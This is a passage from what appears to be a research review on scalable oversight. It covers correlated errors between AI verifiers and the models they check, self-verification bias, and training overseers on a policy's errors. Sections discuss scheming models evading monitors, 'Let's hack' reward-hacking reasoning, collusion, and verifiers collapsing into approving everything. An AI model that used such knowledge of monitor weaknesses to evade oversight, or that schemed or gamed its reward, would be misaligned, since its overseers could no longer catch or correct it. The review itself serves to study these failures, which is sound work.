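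Reading activations does not make two overseers independent. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes with pairs of models that gave their verdicts as text, after adjusting both methods to call the same number of claims true. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, while both mass-mean probes in a pair accepted 9.1%. But the error correlation was 0.25 for text and 0.28 for probes, so the probes did better because they were more accurate. The study did not pair a probe with a text verdict, the combination that worked for Cunningham and colleagues.

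Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on both models' activations to find false claims that both had accepted. A detector that used only the better model's activations did just as well, and probes trained to recognise true claims did better than either. These results favour stronger overseers over more varied ones.

Overseers can also produce very different reports without being useful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares tools that translate a model's activations into text. Given the same activation, the tools described largely different concepts, which overlapped by only 9% to 25% after allowing for chance. Yet a monitor could not tell from any of the descriptions whether the model had used a hint, although a simple probe could find that information in the activation.

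Software offers a clearer contrast, because a verifier can run a program as well as read it. *R2E-Gym* (2025) shows that running and reading have different weaknesses. For most programming problems, fewer than 20% of the AI-written tests distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect solutions and failed correct ones. Verifiers that read the work avoided these weaknesses, but the coding agent's own explanations could mislead them. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), later systems selected better solutions by combining the two.

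Tests miss many errors. *SWE-Proof* (2026) cites audits in which many solutions passed a standard coding benchmark only because its tests were too weak. A model that reads the code can catch some of these errors. In the Django reviews described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 on high effort rejected just over half of the wrong patches that had passed the ordinary tests. The two methods therefore do not miss all the same errors, but the sample cannot show whether their misses are independent, because it contained no patches that the tests had caught.

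A monitor can also read the policy's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that plans to misbehave often appear openly in a model's reasoning, in phrases such as "Let's hack", so reading the reasoning can catch more than reading the actions alone. But the policy produces both, and if it is mistaken rather than deceptive, its reasoning will repeat the mistake and may make it more convincing, as the agents' explanations did in *R2E-Gym*. Test results depend less on the policy's beliefs, provided that the policy did not write the tests.

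### Techniques that share weaknesses

The same question applies to whole methods of making AI safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail:

- developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost;
- AI capabilities become very high or rise suddenly;
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour;
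- AI systems collude;
- training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly;
- checking work is not much easier than doing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | An AI rates outputs by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker system supervises a stronger one | 6 | 0 |
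| Human feedback | People rate outputs | 5 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers change internal features linked to traits such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among AIs, which then learn from the combined result | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | An AI explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |

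The first three techniques fit easily into how developers already train models, and they share five weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering clearly share only one weakness, which is that good behaviour may fail to carry over. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, and suggest that a technique with unusual weaknesses may deserve funding even if it fails more often than others.

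Dung and Mai filled in the table by reasoning from published work, not by running experiments, and they call the results exploratory and uncertain. For example, they write that deception and collusion could affect iterated amplification, but they mark it as safe from both in the table. Even two techniques with the same weakness may not fail at the same time. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, so the results are only indirect evidence about which overseers to choose.

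### Proposals for making models less alike

*The Case for Mixed Deployment* considers the more specific danger that an AI might be *scheming*, or secretly working against its developers. Copies of one model would probably either all scheme or all be honest. The essay argues for deploying several different models, because even a few honest ones could expose the others. For instance, one model might do the main work while models from other companies monitor its most sensitive actions.

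The benefit of mixing model types depends on how danger grows with the share of schemers. One of the essay's examples has a trusted type of model and nine less trusted types. There is a 20% chance that all ten scheme, a 20% chance that none do, and a 60% chance that each type schemes independently, with a 10% chance for the trusted type and 20% for each of the others. If danger rises very steeply with the share of schemers, using only the trusted type leads to catastrophe 26% of the time, and the best mixture reduces this to about 20%. If danger rises in proportion to the share, using only the trusted type is safest.

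The essay lists seven ways to make models less correlated. Researchers have tested some of them, at least in part, on ordinary errors:

- *Models from different labs.* This has the most evidence. Kim and colleagues, Kohli and Gorbett and colleagues all found somewhat lower correlation between developers or model families, with little or no reduction in joint failures where Gorbett and colleagues measured them.
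- *Different training data.* Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining runs used different samples of the same text, which helped. They did not test deliberately different collections.
- *Different instructions.* Varying the style of prompt made little difference in Nogueira and colleagues' study of AI-written programs.
- *Added randomness.* When Kohli made the judges' answers more random, the panel was worth 2.17 effective votes instead of 2.18. The essay also suggests adding noise at other points, which this does not test.

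None of these studies tested the other three proposals. The first is to vary the training objective, so that some models learn from feedback on their outputs alone and others also learn from feedback on their reasoning or activations. The second is to offer AIs different deals in return for cooperation. The third is *gradient routing*, which confines what a model learns from each training environment to a separate part of the network, so that developers can remove different parts to create different versions of the model.

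Even for the proposals that have been tested, the evidence covers only ordinary mistakes, not scheming. Two models might both scheme even if they make quite different factual errors, and they might share many factual errors even if only one of them schemes.

The essay also disagrees with the strongest form of the third view about where to create differences. It recommends creating them mainly in late training, because developers can make many variants from one pretrained model, while pretraining a new model for each one would be prohibitively expensive. Using other companies' models avoids that expense, but if one company's model is much stronger than the rest, its outside monitors will be weaker than the model they check.

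## How far overseers share the errors of the models they check

Overseers don't fail independently of the models they check, which gives developers a reason to train them to fail differently. Shared errors can arise in several ways. An overseer may be lenient and accept most answers, whichever model wrote them. An error may be so hard to spot that most overseers would miss it. Or the overseer may share a weakness with the particular model it checks.

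An overseer can miss an error because it is too lenient, because the error is hard to catch, or because it shares a weakness with the model it checks. A stricter overseer can reduce misses from leniency, and a stronger one can catch more of the hard errors. Only shared weaknesses call for an overseer tailored to the model. Most measures of similarity don't separate these three causes.

### How CAPA measures similarity

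Goel and colleagues call their similarity measure CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It compares how often two models agree on multiple-choice questions with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. If the models give option o the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o), that chance is the sum of p₁(o)p₂(o) over the options. The expected agreement is

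a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option, assuming that all wrong options are equally tempting.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. CAPA then depends on what the models answer when both are wrong, which error consistency ignores:

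| On the 12 questions that both get wrong | Observed agreement | CAPA | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Always different wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

CAPA's assumption about wrong options is a weakness, because if a question has one especially plausible wrong answer, CAPA rises for any two models that choose it, even if they have nothing else in common.

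### Similar judges and similar teachers

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

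More accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges more closely, which explains part of the correlation. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained significant for all nine. The correlation alone does not show whether a judge accepts more answers from a similar model because it misses more of that model's errors or because it rejects fewer of that model's correct answers.

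Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained student models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from weaker supervisor models that had already learned the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy.

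On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. Some of the gain came from knowledge that the students lacked. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student would have got wrong even after training on correct answers, the supervised student was right 42% of the time. A policy may therefore learn more from a reward model that differs from it.

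These results are correlations. Goel and colleagues point out that researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it worse to show that similarity is the cause. The diversity objectives described earlier have mostly failed to do that in large models.

### Whether stronger models make more similar mistakes

Shared errors may become a greater concern as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, meaning they were more similar. This agrees with the regression by Kim and colleagues, in which accurate models more often gave the same wrong answer. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

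Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of the similarity is real. They reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each answer option's difficulty. They used these estimates to predict how often each model should be right, then checked whether the models' deviations from the predictions were correlated. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations and turned some strongly positive ones slightly negative. Eckhardt and Lee had made the same point about programs, which fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others.

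But the estimate of difficulty depends on which models the analysis includes. If every model in the sample makes the same mistake, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement, so agreement alone cannot show how much of the overlap comes from a shared weakness. Their analysis also does not settle whether similarity rises with capability.

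Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that tempting wrong answers do not fully explain why models make the same errors. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They also measured how differently the two models wrote by testing how poorly their responses to unrelated prompts compressed together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and for differences in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22.

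The most recent models still share many errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average error correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. The study did not test whether this overlap grows with capability. Weak models can also be very alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of a group of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.84 across 62 questions, after allowing for question difficulty.

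Chen also tested 67 models on competition mathematics. The *co-failure rate*, the share of cases on which every model in a group is wrong, was 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3%. The 5.2% represents just 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail. Still, the result suggests that a small set of errors would get past any of these models used as an overseer that checks answers by solving the problem itself.

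However, when several models make the same error, some other model usually gets the question right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A developer therefore needs to know which model to trust.

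### Separating the causes of a missed error

*Verification Mirage* comes closest to separating leniency, hard errors and weaknesses specific to a pair of overseer and model. Six small vision-language models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh session. The models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones.

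To find out why, the researchers had all six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had given, without telling them which model had written it. That produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. A model missed an error whenever it accepted an answer, since all the answers were wrong.

They analysed the verdicts with a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that estimates several influences on the odds of acceptance at once. It estimates each verifier's general leniency and how easily verifiers accept each answering model's errors. It also allows for differences between datasets, questions and individual answers that are unusually easy to accept, and questions that are unusually hard for one verifier. A final term for each verifier measures how much the odds of acceptance change when the wrong answer is its own.

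An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the verifier treats its own errors like anyone else's. All six ratios were well above 1. The last column of this table shows what each ratio would mean for a verifier that accepts half of comparable errors by other models:

| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors (95% interval) | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 70% |
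| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 90% |

This is strong evidence of an effect specific to the pair, at least when a model checks itself. But a model might accept its own answers more often whether they are right or wrong. A second test therefore used 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones.

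The difference, about 7 points (95% interval 2 to 12), is the part of the preference that applies only to errors. It varied widely between models, from 26 points for Gemma to −7 for Phi-4. A developer could offset a model's general preference for its own answers by setting a stricter threshold for them, but that would not remove an extra tendency to accept its own errors.

Hiding the answer from the verifier did not help either. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. *Verification Mirage* therefore tests another method, in which the model does three things:

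1. It answers the question again and turns any disagreement with the original answer into a specific question about the image, such as which side a mark is on.
2. It answers that question in a fresh session without seeing either of the two answers.
3. It decides which answer the observation supports, without knowing which one was the original.

The averages across all models and datasets, with the false-alarm rates worked out from the published miss rates and balanced accuracies, were:

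| Method | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 73% | 16% |
| Solve again and compare | 90% | 5% |
| Specific question about the image | 40% | 38% |

The specific question nearly halved the miss rate but more than doubled the false alarms. Overall, it still distinguished right from wrong answers better, accepting correct answers about 22 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with only 11 points for the ordinary check. A model can therefore miss fewer of its own errors if it looks for different evidence when checking, though it remains a poor verifier.

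Errors that a checker accepts can also persist when a model uses the checker's verdicts to revise its work. After five rounds of ordinary self-checking, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, while with the new method it stayed at 41.3%.

### A common tendency to accept

Leniency also accounts for many misses when models judge each other's text. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges typically accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted every comment would be right more than 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones.

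The judges mostly caught the same invalid comments. If 14 judges each caught 25% of them independently, a majority would reject only about 1%. The actual majority rejected 19.2%. Jain and colleagues also tried rejecting any comment that at least four of the 14 judges called invalid. This rule accepted 95.5% of the valid comments but caught only 30.9% of the invalid ones.

If two overseers check the same answers and each accepts more than half of the wrong ones, they must miss some of the same errors, however different their weaknesses are. Suppose each accepts 71% of the wrong answers. If their misses were independent, about 50% of the wrong answers would get past both. Even if their misses overlapped as little as possible, 42% would, because the two shares add up to 142%. Gorbett and colleagues found that this constraint applied to just over half of the model pairs that gave verdicts as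 text, because the models tended to answer yes. Training such overseers to fail differently can achieve little until they become stricter.

### Frontier models that check their own proofs

Medical images may be an unusually hard case for small models. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested stronger models on a task closer to the frontier. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to recent problems from mathematics competitions, and experts marked all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. The researchers then asked 29 verifiers to judge the same work. Five of them show the range:

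| Verifier | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 2% |

The weaker verifiers accepted almost everything, as Jain and colleagues' judges did. The experts marked every step that relied on an earlier error as wrong, so a verifier that missed the first error may also have missed the steps that relied on it. Some of the verifiers' misses are therefore not separate failures.

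Researchers need to compare several verifiers to tell whether a model has a blind spot for its own mistakes. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. All three models caught Claude's errors most easily, and Claude was the weakest of the three at solving the problems.

Gemini showed some preference for its own correct work, accepting 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. The experiment used solutions from only three models and lacked the statistical adjustments in *Verification Mirage*, so it does not rule out a smaller tendency for models to miss their own errors.

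Pandit and colleagues combined votes from up to 16 quick attempts by the same verifier, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, and found no meaningful improvement over one attempt. The attempts probably missed many of the same errors. Letting the model reason for longer helped more, raising its score from 60 to 71 out of 100.

### The share that is specific to the pair

In *Verification Mirage*, verifiers accepted about 71% of their own wrong answers, and they accepted their own errors 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' errors. If another model had made comparable errors, they would have accepted about 53%. So roughly three-quarters of the misses would have happened anyway, because the verifiers were lenient or the errors were hard to spot. Only about 7 of the 17.6 points, or a tenth of the misses, go beyond a general preference for the model's own answers. These shares are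 approximate because the 71% and the 17.6 points come from different samples.

A model that checks itself is close to the worst case for shared errors. A different model from the same family shares only slightly more errors with the model it checks than a model from another family does. Earlier comparisons across developers showed this, and Chen's tests of newer models confirm it.

Lu and colleagues tested 108 pairings of models from different families and found that verifiers still accepted more wrong answers from models whose outputs resembled their own. A developer could therefore choose a less similar verifier without any special training, but would also need to check how often it raises false alarms. When Song compared reviewers on code, GPT-5.4 found 40.0% of the planted errors, and the model that wrote the code found 36.7% when it reviewed its work in a fresh session. But only 35.6%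 of the problems GPT-5.4 reported were real, compared with 46.9% for the model that wrote the code.

The evidence therefore supports making overseers stricter and stronger before fitting them to a particular policy. Fitting has the strongest case when a model checks its own work, as in Codex, where the same model writes and reviews. Even then, the effect probably varies widely between models. MedGemma's odds of accepting a wrong answer rose more than eightfold when the answer was its own, while GPT-5 caught more of its own errors than of Gemini's.

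## Training an overseer on the errors of one particular policy

A developer can train an overseer on the mistakes of the policy it will check. Several groups have done roughly this, often with large gains. It is much less clear whether the training made those overseers fail differently from the policy or only made them better at checking.

### Complementing a fixed partner

The theory comes from research on sharing decisions between a model and a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced *learning to defer*, in which a model either answers a case or passes it to a partner. The partner is fixed, and could be a doctor or another company's model. Let s be 1 if the model passes a case on and 0 if it answers. Training minimises the average of

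(1 − s) × (the model's loss) + s × (the partner's loss).

The model isn't penalized for mistakes on cases it passes to its partner, so training can focus on the others. If the partner were equally reliable on every case, this would reduce to an older method in which a model abstains whenever it is unsure. Usually, though, the partner is less reliable on some cases than on others. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting one kind of melanoma but should still answer if the doctor is even worse at it.

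Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the best rule is to defer whenever the partner is at least as likely to be right as the model. A model that is 70% sure should answer if the doctor gets 60% of such cases right. A model that is 90% sure should defer to a doctor who gets 95% right. To learn this rule, they treat "defer" as one more possible answer and use the loss

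−w log P(correct answer) − c log P(defer).

Here c is 1 if the partner is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight w is 1 if the partner is wrong and α if it is right, so a smaller α shifts training towards the partner's errors. If the partner gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, its 100 errors carry a tenth of the weight in the first term when α = 1 and half when α = 1/9. Boosting would also give them half the weight.

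However, Mozannar and Sontag also show that a model with no limits on what it can learn would give the same answers with or without a partner, and the partner would affect only when the model defers. Training a model to complement a partner changes its answers only if the model is too limited to fit some of the data without doing worse on the rest. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the model can only separate the classes with a straight line. One line fitted to both groups would probably fail on both. If the partner already handles the larger group perfectly, the model should fit the smaller one.

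Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, found the same dependence in practice. They trained small neural networks to classify galaxies and to detect the spread of breast cancer, each with human partners. One set of networks learned the task alone, and the researchers added a rule for consulting the human afterwards. The other set learned the task and the rule together. The table gives the average reduction in loss from learning them together, where loss combines wrong answers with the cost of consulting people:

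| Task | One layer | Two layers, fewer units | Two layers, more units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 38.9% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Cancer | 4.5% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

In the cancer task, more than 68% of the human errors fell in a group containing only 10% of the images. Networks trained alone were wrong on 29% of that group. Networks trained to complement the humans made no errors on it, but they made more errors than the others on a group that the humans classified almost perfectly. This is the best demonstration that training can move a model's errors away from those of a fixed partner. But there were only 127 images, so the improvement on the first group amounts to about four images, and the total loss fell by just 2%.

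Joint training helped more when Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. The average gain for the larger cancer network rose from 0.03% to 1.7%. This is encouraging for oversight, where missing an error is often worse than raising a false alarm.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a later finding that minimising the loss from Mozannar and Sontag may miss a perfect division of labour, even if one exists, when the model is limited in what it can learn. This is the situation in which complementing a partner matters. Researchers have since proposed losses that avoid the problem.

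### A recipe for overseers

An overseer's job differs from deferral in one important way. A model that defers can be useless on the cases its partner handles well, because nobody uses its answers there. An overseer checks those cases too, and if it is bad at them it will reject correct work. The objective therefore needs a price for false alarms. With policy error rate p, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, a developer can minimise

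pm + λ(1 − p)f,

where λ is the cost of rejecting a correct output relative to that of accepting a wrong one. Accepting an output has an expected cost equal to the probability that it is wrong, and rejecting it costs λ times the probability that it is right. The best overseer therefore rejects an output when its probability of being wrong exceeds λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 0.25, it rejects anything with more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

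The rule doesn't mention difference, and for a perfect overseer it wouldn't depend on the policy either, because that overseer would recognize a wrong answer from any policy. The policy matters when the overseer can't tell whether an answer is right. For example, if an overseer can't check a certain kind of date calculation, and one policy gets 30% of them wrong while another gets 5% wrong, it should reject the first policy's calculations and accept the second's. It can learn this only from the errors of the policy it will check. Training on those errors may also help a limited overseer use its capacity where the policy is weak, as in the cancer example.

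In practice, the recipe has four steps:

1. Run the policy on realistic tasks and save its outputs, together with anything else the overseer will see.
2. Label each output with a trusted check, such as hidden tests, a reference solution or an expert.
3. Train the overseer to accept or reject the outputs, with extra weight on the policy's errors.
4. On fresh outputs, set the overseer's threshold to give the chosen false-alarm rate, then measure its miss rate.

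The second step is the hardest because reliable labels are scarce. To collect 1,000 errors, a developer has to label about 10,000 outputs if the policy's error rate is 10%, and about 100,000 if it is 1%. The policy itself is cheap to run, whereas research on human partners has had to limit how many answers it collects from them, as in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022).

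The check also misses some kinds of error. If the policy makes 100 errors and the check misses 20, training will teach the overseer to accept those 20. Testing with the same check won't reveal the problem, because it will mark them as correct there too. A developer with a reliable, easy-to-run check for a task may also not need an AI overseer for that task. The recipe is most useful when the check works in training but is unavailable or impractical in deployment, and the overseer can apply what it learned to tasks that nobody can check.

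A penalty on agreement needs no labels, but only labels can direct the overseer's disagreement towards the policy's errors. Without them, the penalty works poorly when the policy is usually right. Suppose a policy gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and an overseer initially agrees with every answer. If a penalty makes the overseer disagree with 100 answers at random, it will catch ten errors and reject 90 correct answers. Even if the penalty makes the overseer five times as likely to disagree with a wrong answer as with a right one, 64% of its disagreements will be wrong.

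### Learning from a reference solution

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) follows much of this method and gets more out of each label. Knowing the correct final answer shows that a solution is wrong, but not where it went wrong. A model that can't find the error by itself often can when given a reference solution, because it then only has to compare the two.

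The main experiments use the language model Qwen3-8B in three roles. The policy attempts a problem. A "teacher" sees the attempt and the reference solution, and writes a verdict with feedback. The verifier sees only the attempt, and training moves its verdicts and feedback towards the teacher's. Training also rewards the verifier for each correct verdict. At test time there is no reference solution. If the verifier rejects an attempt, the policy uses the feedback to try again, for up to 20 rounds.

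The gains were large. On science problems, the policy's final answers were correct this often:

| Problems | No verifier | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 11.5% | 11.4% | 42.4% |
| Hardest | 1.5% | 2.1% | 21.0% |

On hard mathematics problems, the trained verifier raised final accuracy to 27.4%, compared with 20.6% for the untrained one. Training could also make up for a verifier's smaller size, since a trained verifier with half as many parameters as the policy reached 26.4%.

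These scores measure more than error detection, because a stricter verifier gives the policy more attempts and better feedback makes each new attempt more likely to succeed. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifiers' verdicts with the true ones, feedback from the trained verifier still added 3.2 percentage points on hard mathematics over feedback from the untrained one. Comparing the verifiers when they had accepted the same share of solutions gives better evidence on detection. The solutions that the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct as those the untrained one accepted, so it had not simply become stricter.

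In one problem, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are the numbers 1 to 2,020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2,020. The policy assumed that the sequence settles at the simple average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1,010, but the correct answer is 1,347. The untrained verifier accepted the policy's answer, while the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption. But the trained verifier's reasons are not always sound. In a problem about a slow watch, it rejected a wrong answer partly because it objected to the policy's elapsed time of 140 hours, but it then gave 140 hours as the correct figure.

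The verifier learned from the policy's own attempts, so it may have learned that policy's habits, but it may equally have become better at checking mathematics and science in general. Wu and Raghunathan compared several training methods, but they did not train a verifier on another model's attempts, which could have distinguished these two explanations.

### Rewarding tests that catch wrong code

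Coding agents often write tests for their own patches, and an agent that misunderstands the task can make the same mistake in both. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write better tests. For each bug report, the model wrote a patch and a test. The researchers then ran the test on altered versions of the patch and on the model's other attempts at the same bug, using only those that a trusted set of tests had shown to be wrong. The more of these wrong patches the test caught, the more reward the model earned. The model also lost 0.5 points if its test accepted a wrong patch of its own and 0.25 if the test rejected a correct one.

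On a fixed collection of patches for new bug reports, the share of wrong patches that the tests missed fell from 27.0% to 12.6%, and the tests also accepted more of the correct patches. Rewarding the model only for correct patches produced about a third of the improvement in rejecting wrong ones, so most of that improvement came from rewarding the tests for catching errors. But the wrong patches came from several systems, so the result is evidence that the verifier improved generally, not that it adapted to its own policy.

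If training on a policy's errors teaches the overseer something specific to that policy, the overseer should need new examples as the policy changes. *PAG* (2025) offers some support for this. It compared two verifiers for mathematics, one trained on the policy's answers from before the policy's own training began, and the other on fresh answers after every update to the policy. The policy reached higher final accuracy with the second verifier, but that verifier also saw more varied answers, which could explain the advantage.

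### When the policy and the overseer share weights

Using one set of weights for both jobs saves the cost of a separate overseer, and it ensures that the overseer always sees the current policy's errors. It also lets training raise the reward by making the overseer more lenient. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and mentioning Paris. A verifier judged each requirement separately, and the reward was based on the share that it considered satisfied. A rule-based program then measured true performance on the benchmark IFEval:

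| Verifier | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The policy, with shared weights | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy as it was before training | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |

Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to *always-yes collapse*, in which the verifier approves almost everything. They give two reasons. First, the policy and verifier start with the same biases, so the verifier is most overconfident about the answers the policy is most likely to produce. Second, a training update can increase the reward either by improving the answers or by making the verifier approve more often, and the objective does not favour the former. Keeping the verifier fixed at its starting point prevented the fall but brought no improvement.

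They then stabilised the shared model by averaging several verdicts for each requirement, training the verifier on examples with known labels, and penalising yes votes on answers that had failed at least one requirement. With these changes alone, the best score after 100 steps was 75.6%. Adding the policy's recent outputs to the verifier's training raised it to 76.3%, and taking more votes raised it to 77.0%.

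The gain from 75.6% to 76.3% comes closest to isolating the effect of training on the policy's own errors, and it equals about four of the benchmark's 541 prompts. The labels for the recent outputs also came from the verifier's own votes, so the verifier could not learn about errors that it consistently approved. The separate verifiers did far better, but they were also larger, so it is unclear how much their different origin helped.

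In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) found a similar failure in a model that both creates images and judges how well they match a description. They define *self-verifier capture* as a rise in the model's scores for its own images while outside judges' scores fall. To find the cause, they compared a judge that shared the generator's changing weights with one whose weights stayed fixed.

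Both failed, and the generator's score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their descriptions, fell by 7.6 points with the fixed judge and 9.4 with the shared one. The images still looked normal, but details drifted from the description. For example, a white truck became a van. With the fixed judge, the generator had learned to produce images that the judge overrated. With the shared judge, training had also damaged the judge, whose score for ranking a fixed set of good and bad images fell from 0.81 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

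Chen and Pan also tried retraining the judge on the generator's latest images, using labels from the judge itself instead of a trusted, independent source. This did little good. After each of five rounds, the judge's agreement with outside judges recovered for a while, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

Their repair lets the judge follow the generator for 250 training steps and then fixes it. From then on, outside judges score about one image in 16, chosen mainly from those that the generator's changing weights have come to overrate. The system also learns from these scores how to correct the fixed judge's scores for the remaining images. The GenEval results, out of 100, were:

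| Training reward | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.5 | 73.0 |
| Fixed judge alone | 44.9 | 69.4 |
| Fixed judge with outside scores on 1 in 16 images | 54.4 | 75.5 |
| Full method | 60.2 | 79.2 |
| A separate model that judges every image | 56.0 | 76.8 |

The full method also scores versions of each image with added noise, which accounts for part of its gain over using outside scores alone. As in the recipe, the correction is fitted to one policy's errors, but information about those errors comes from judges with separate weights. This fits the view that an overseer needs separate evidence at least as well as the view that training can make it fail differently from the policy.

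### Reward models with different tastes

A developer can also train several judges in sequence, so that each covers what the earlier ones miss. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to represent people who disagree. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a single reward model that scores A higher represents the preference as unanimous, which gives a squared error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Two reward models, one that scores A higher with a weight of 0.7 and one that scores B higher with a weight of 0.3, match the 70/30 split exactly.

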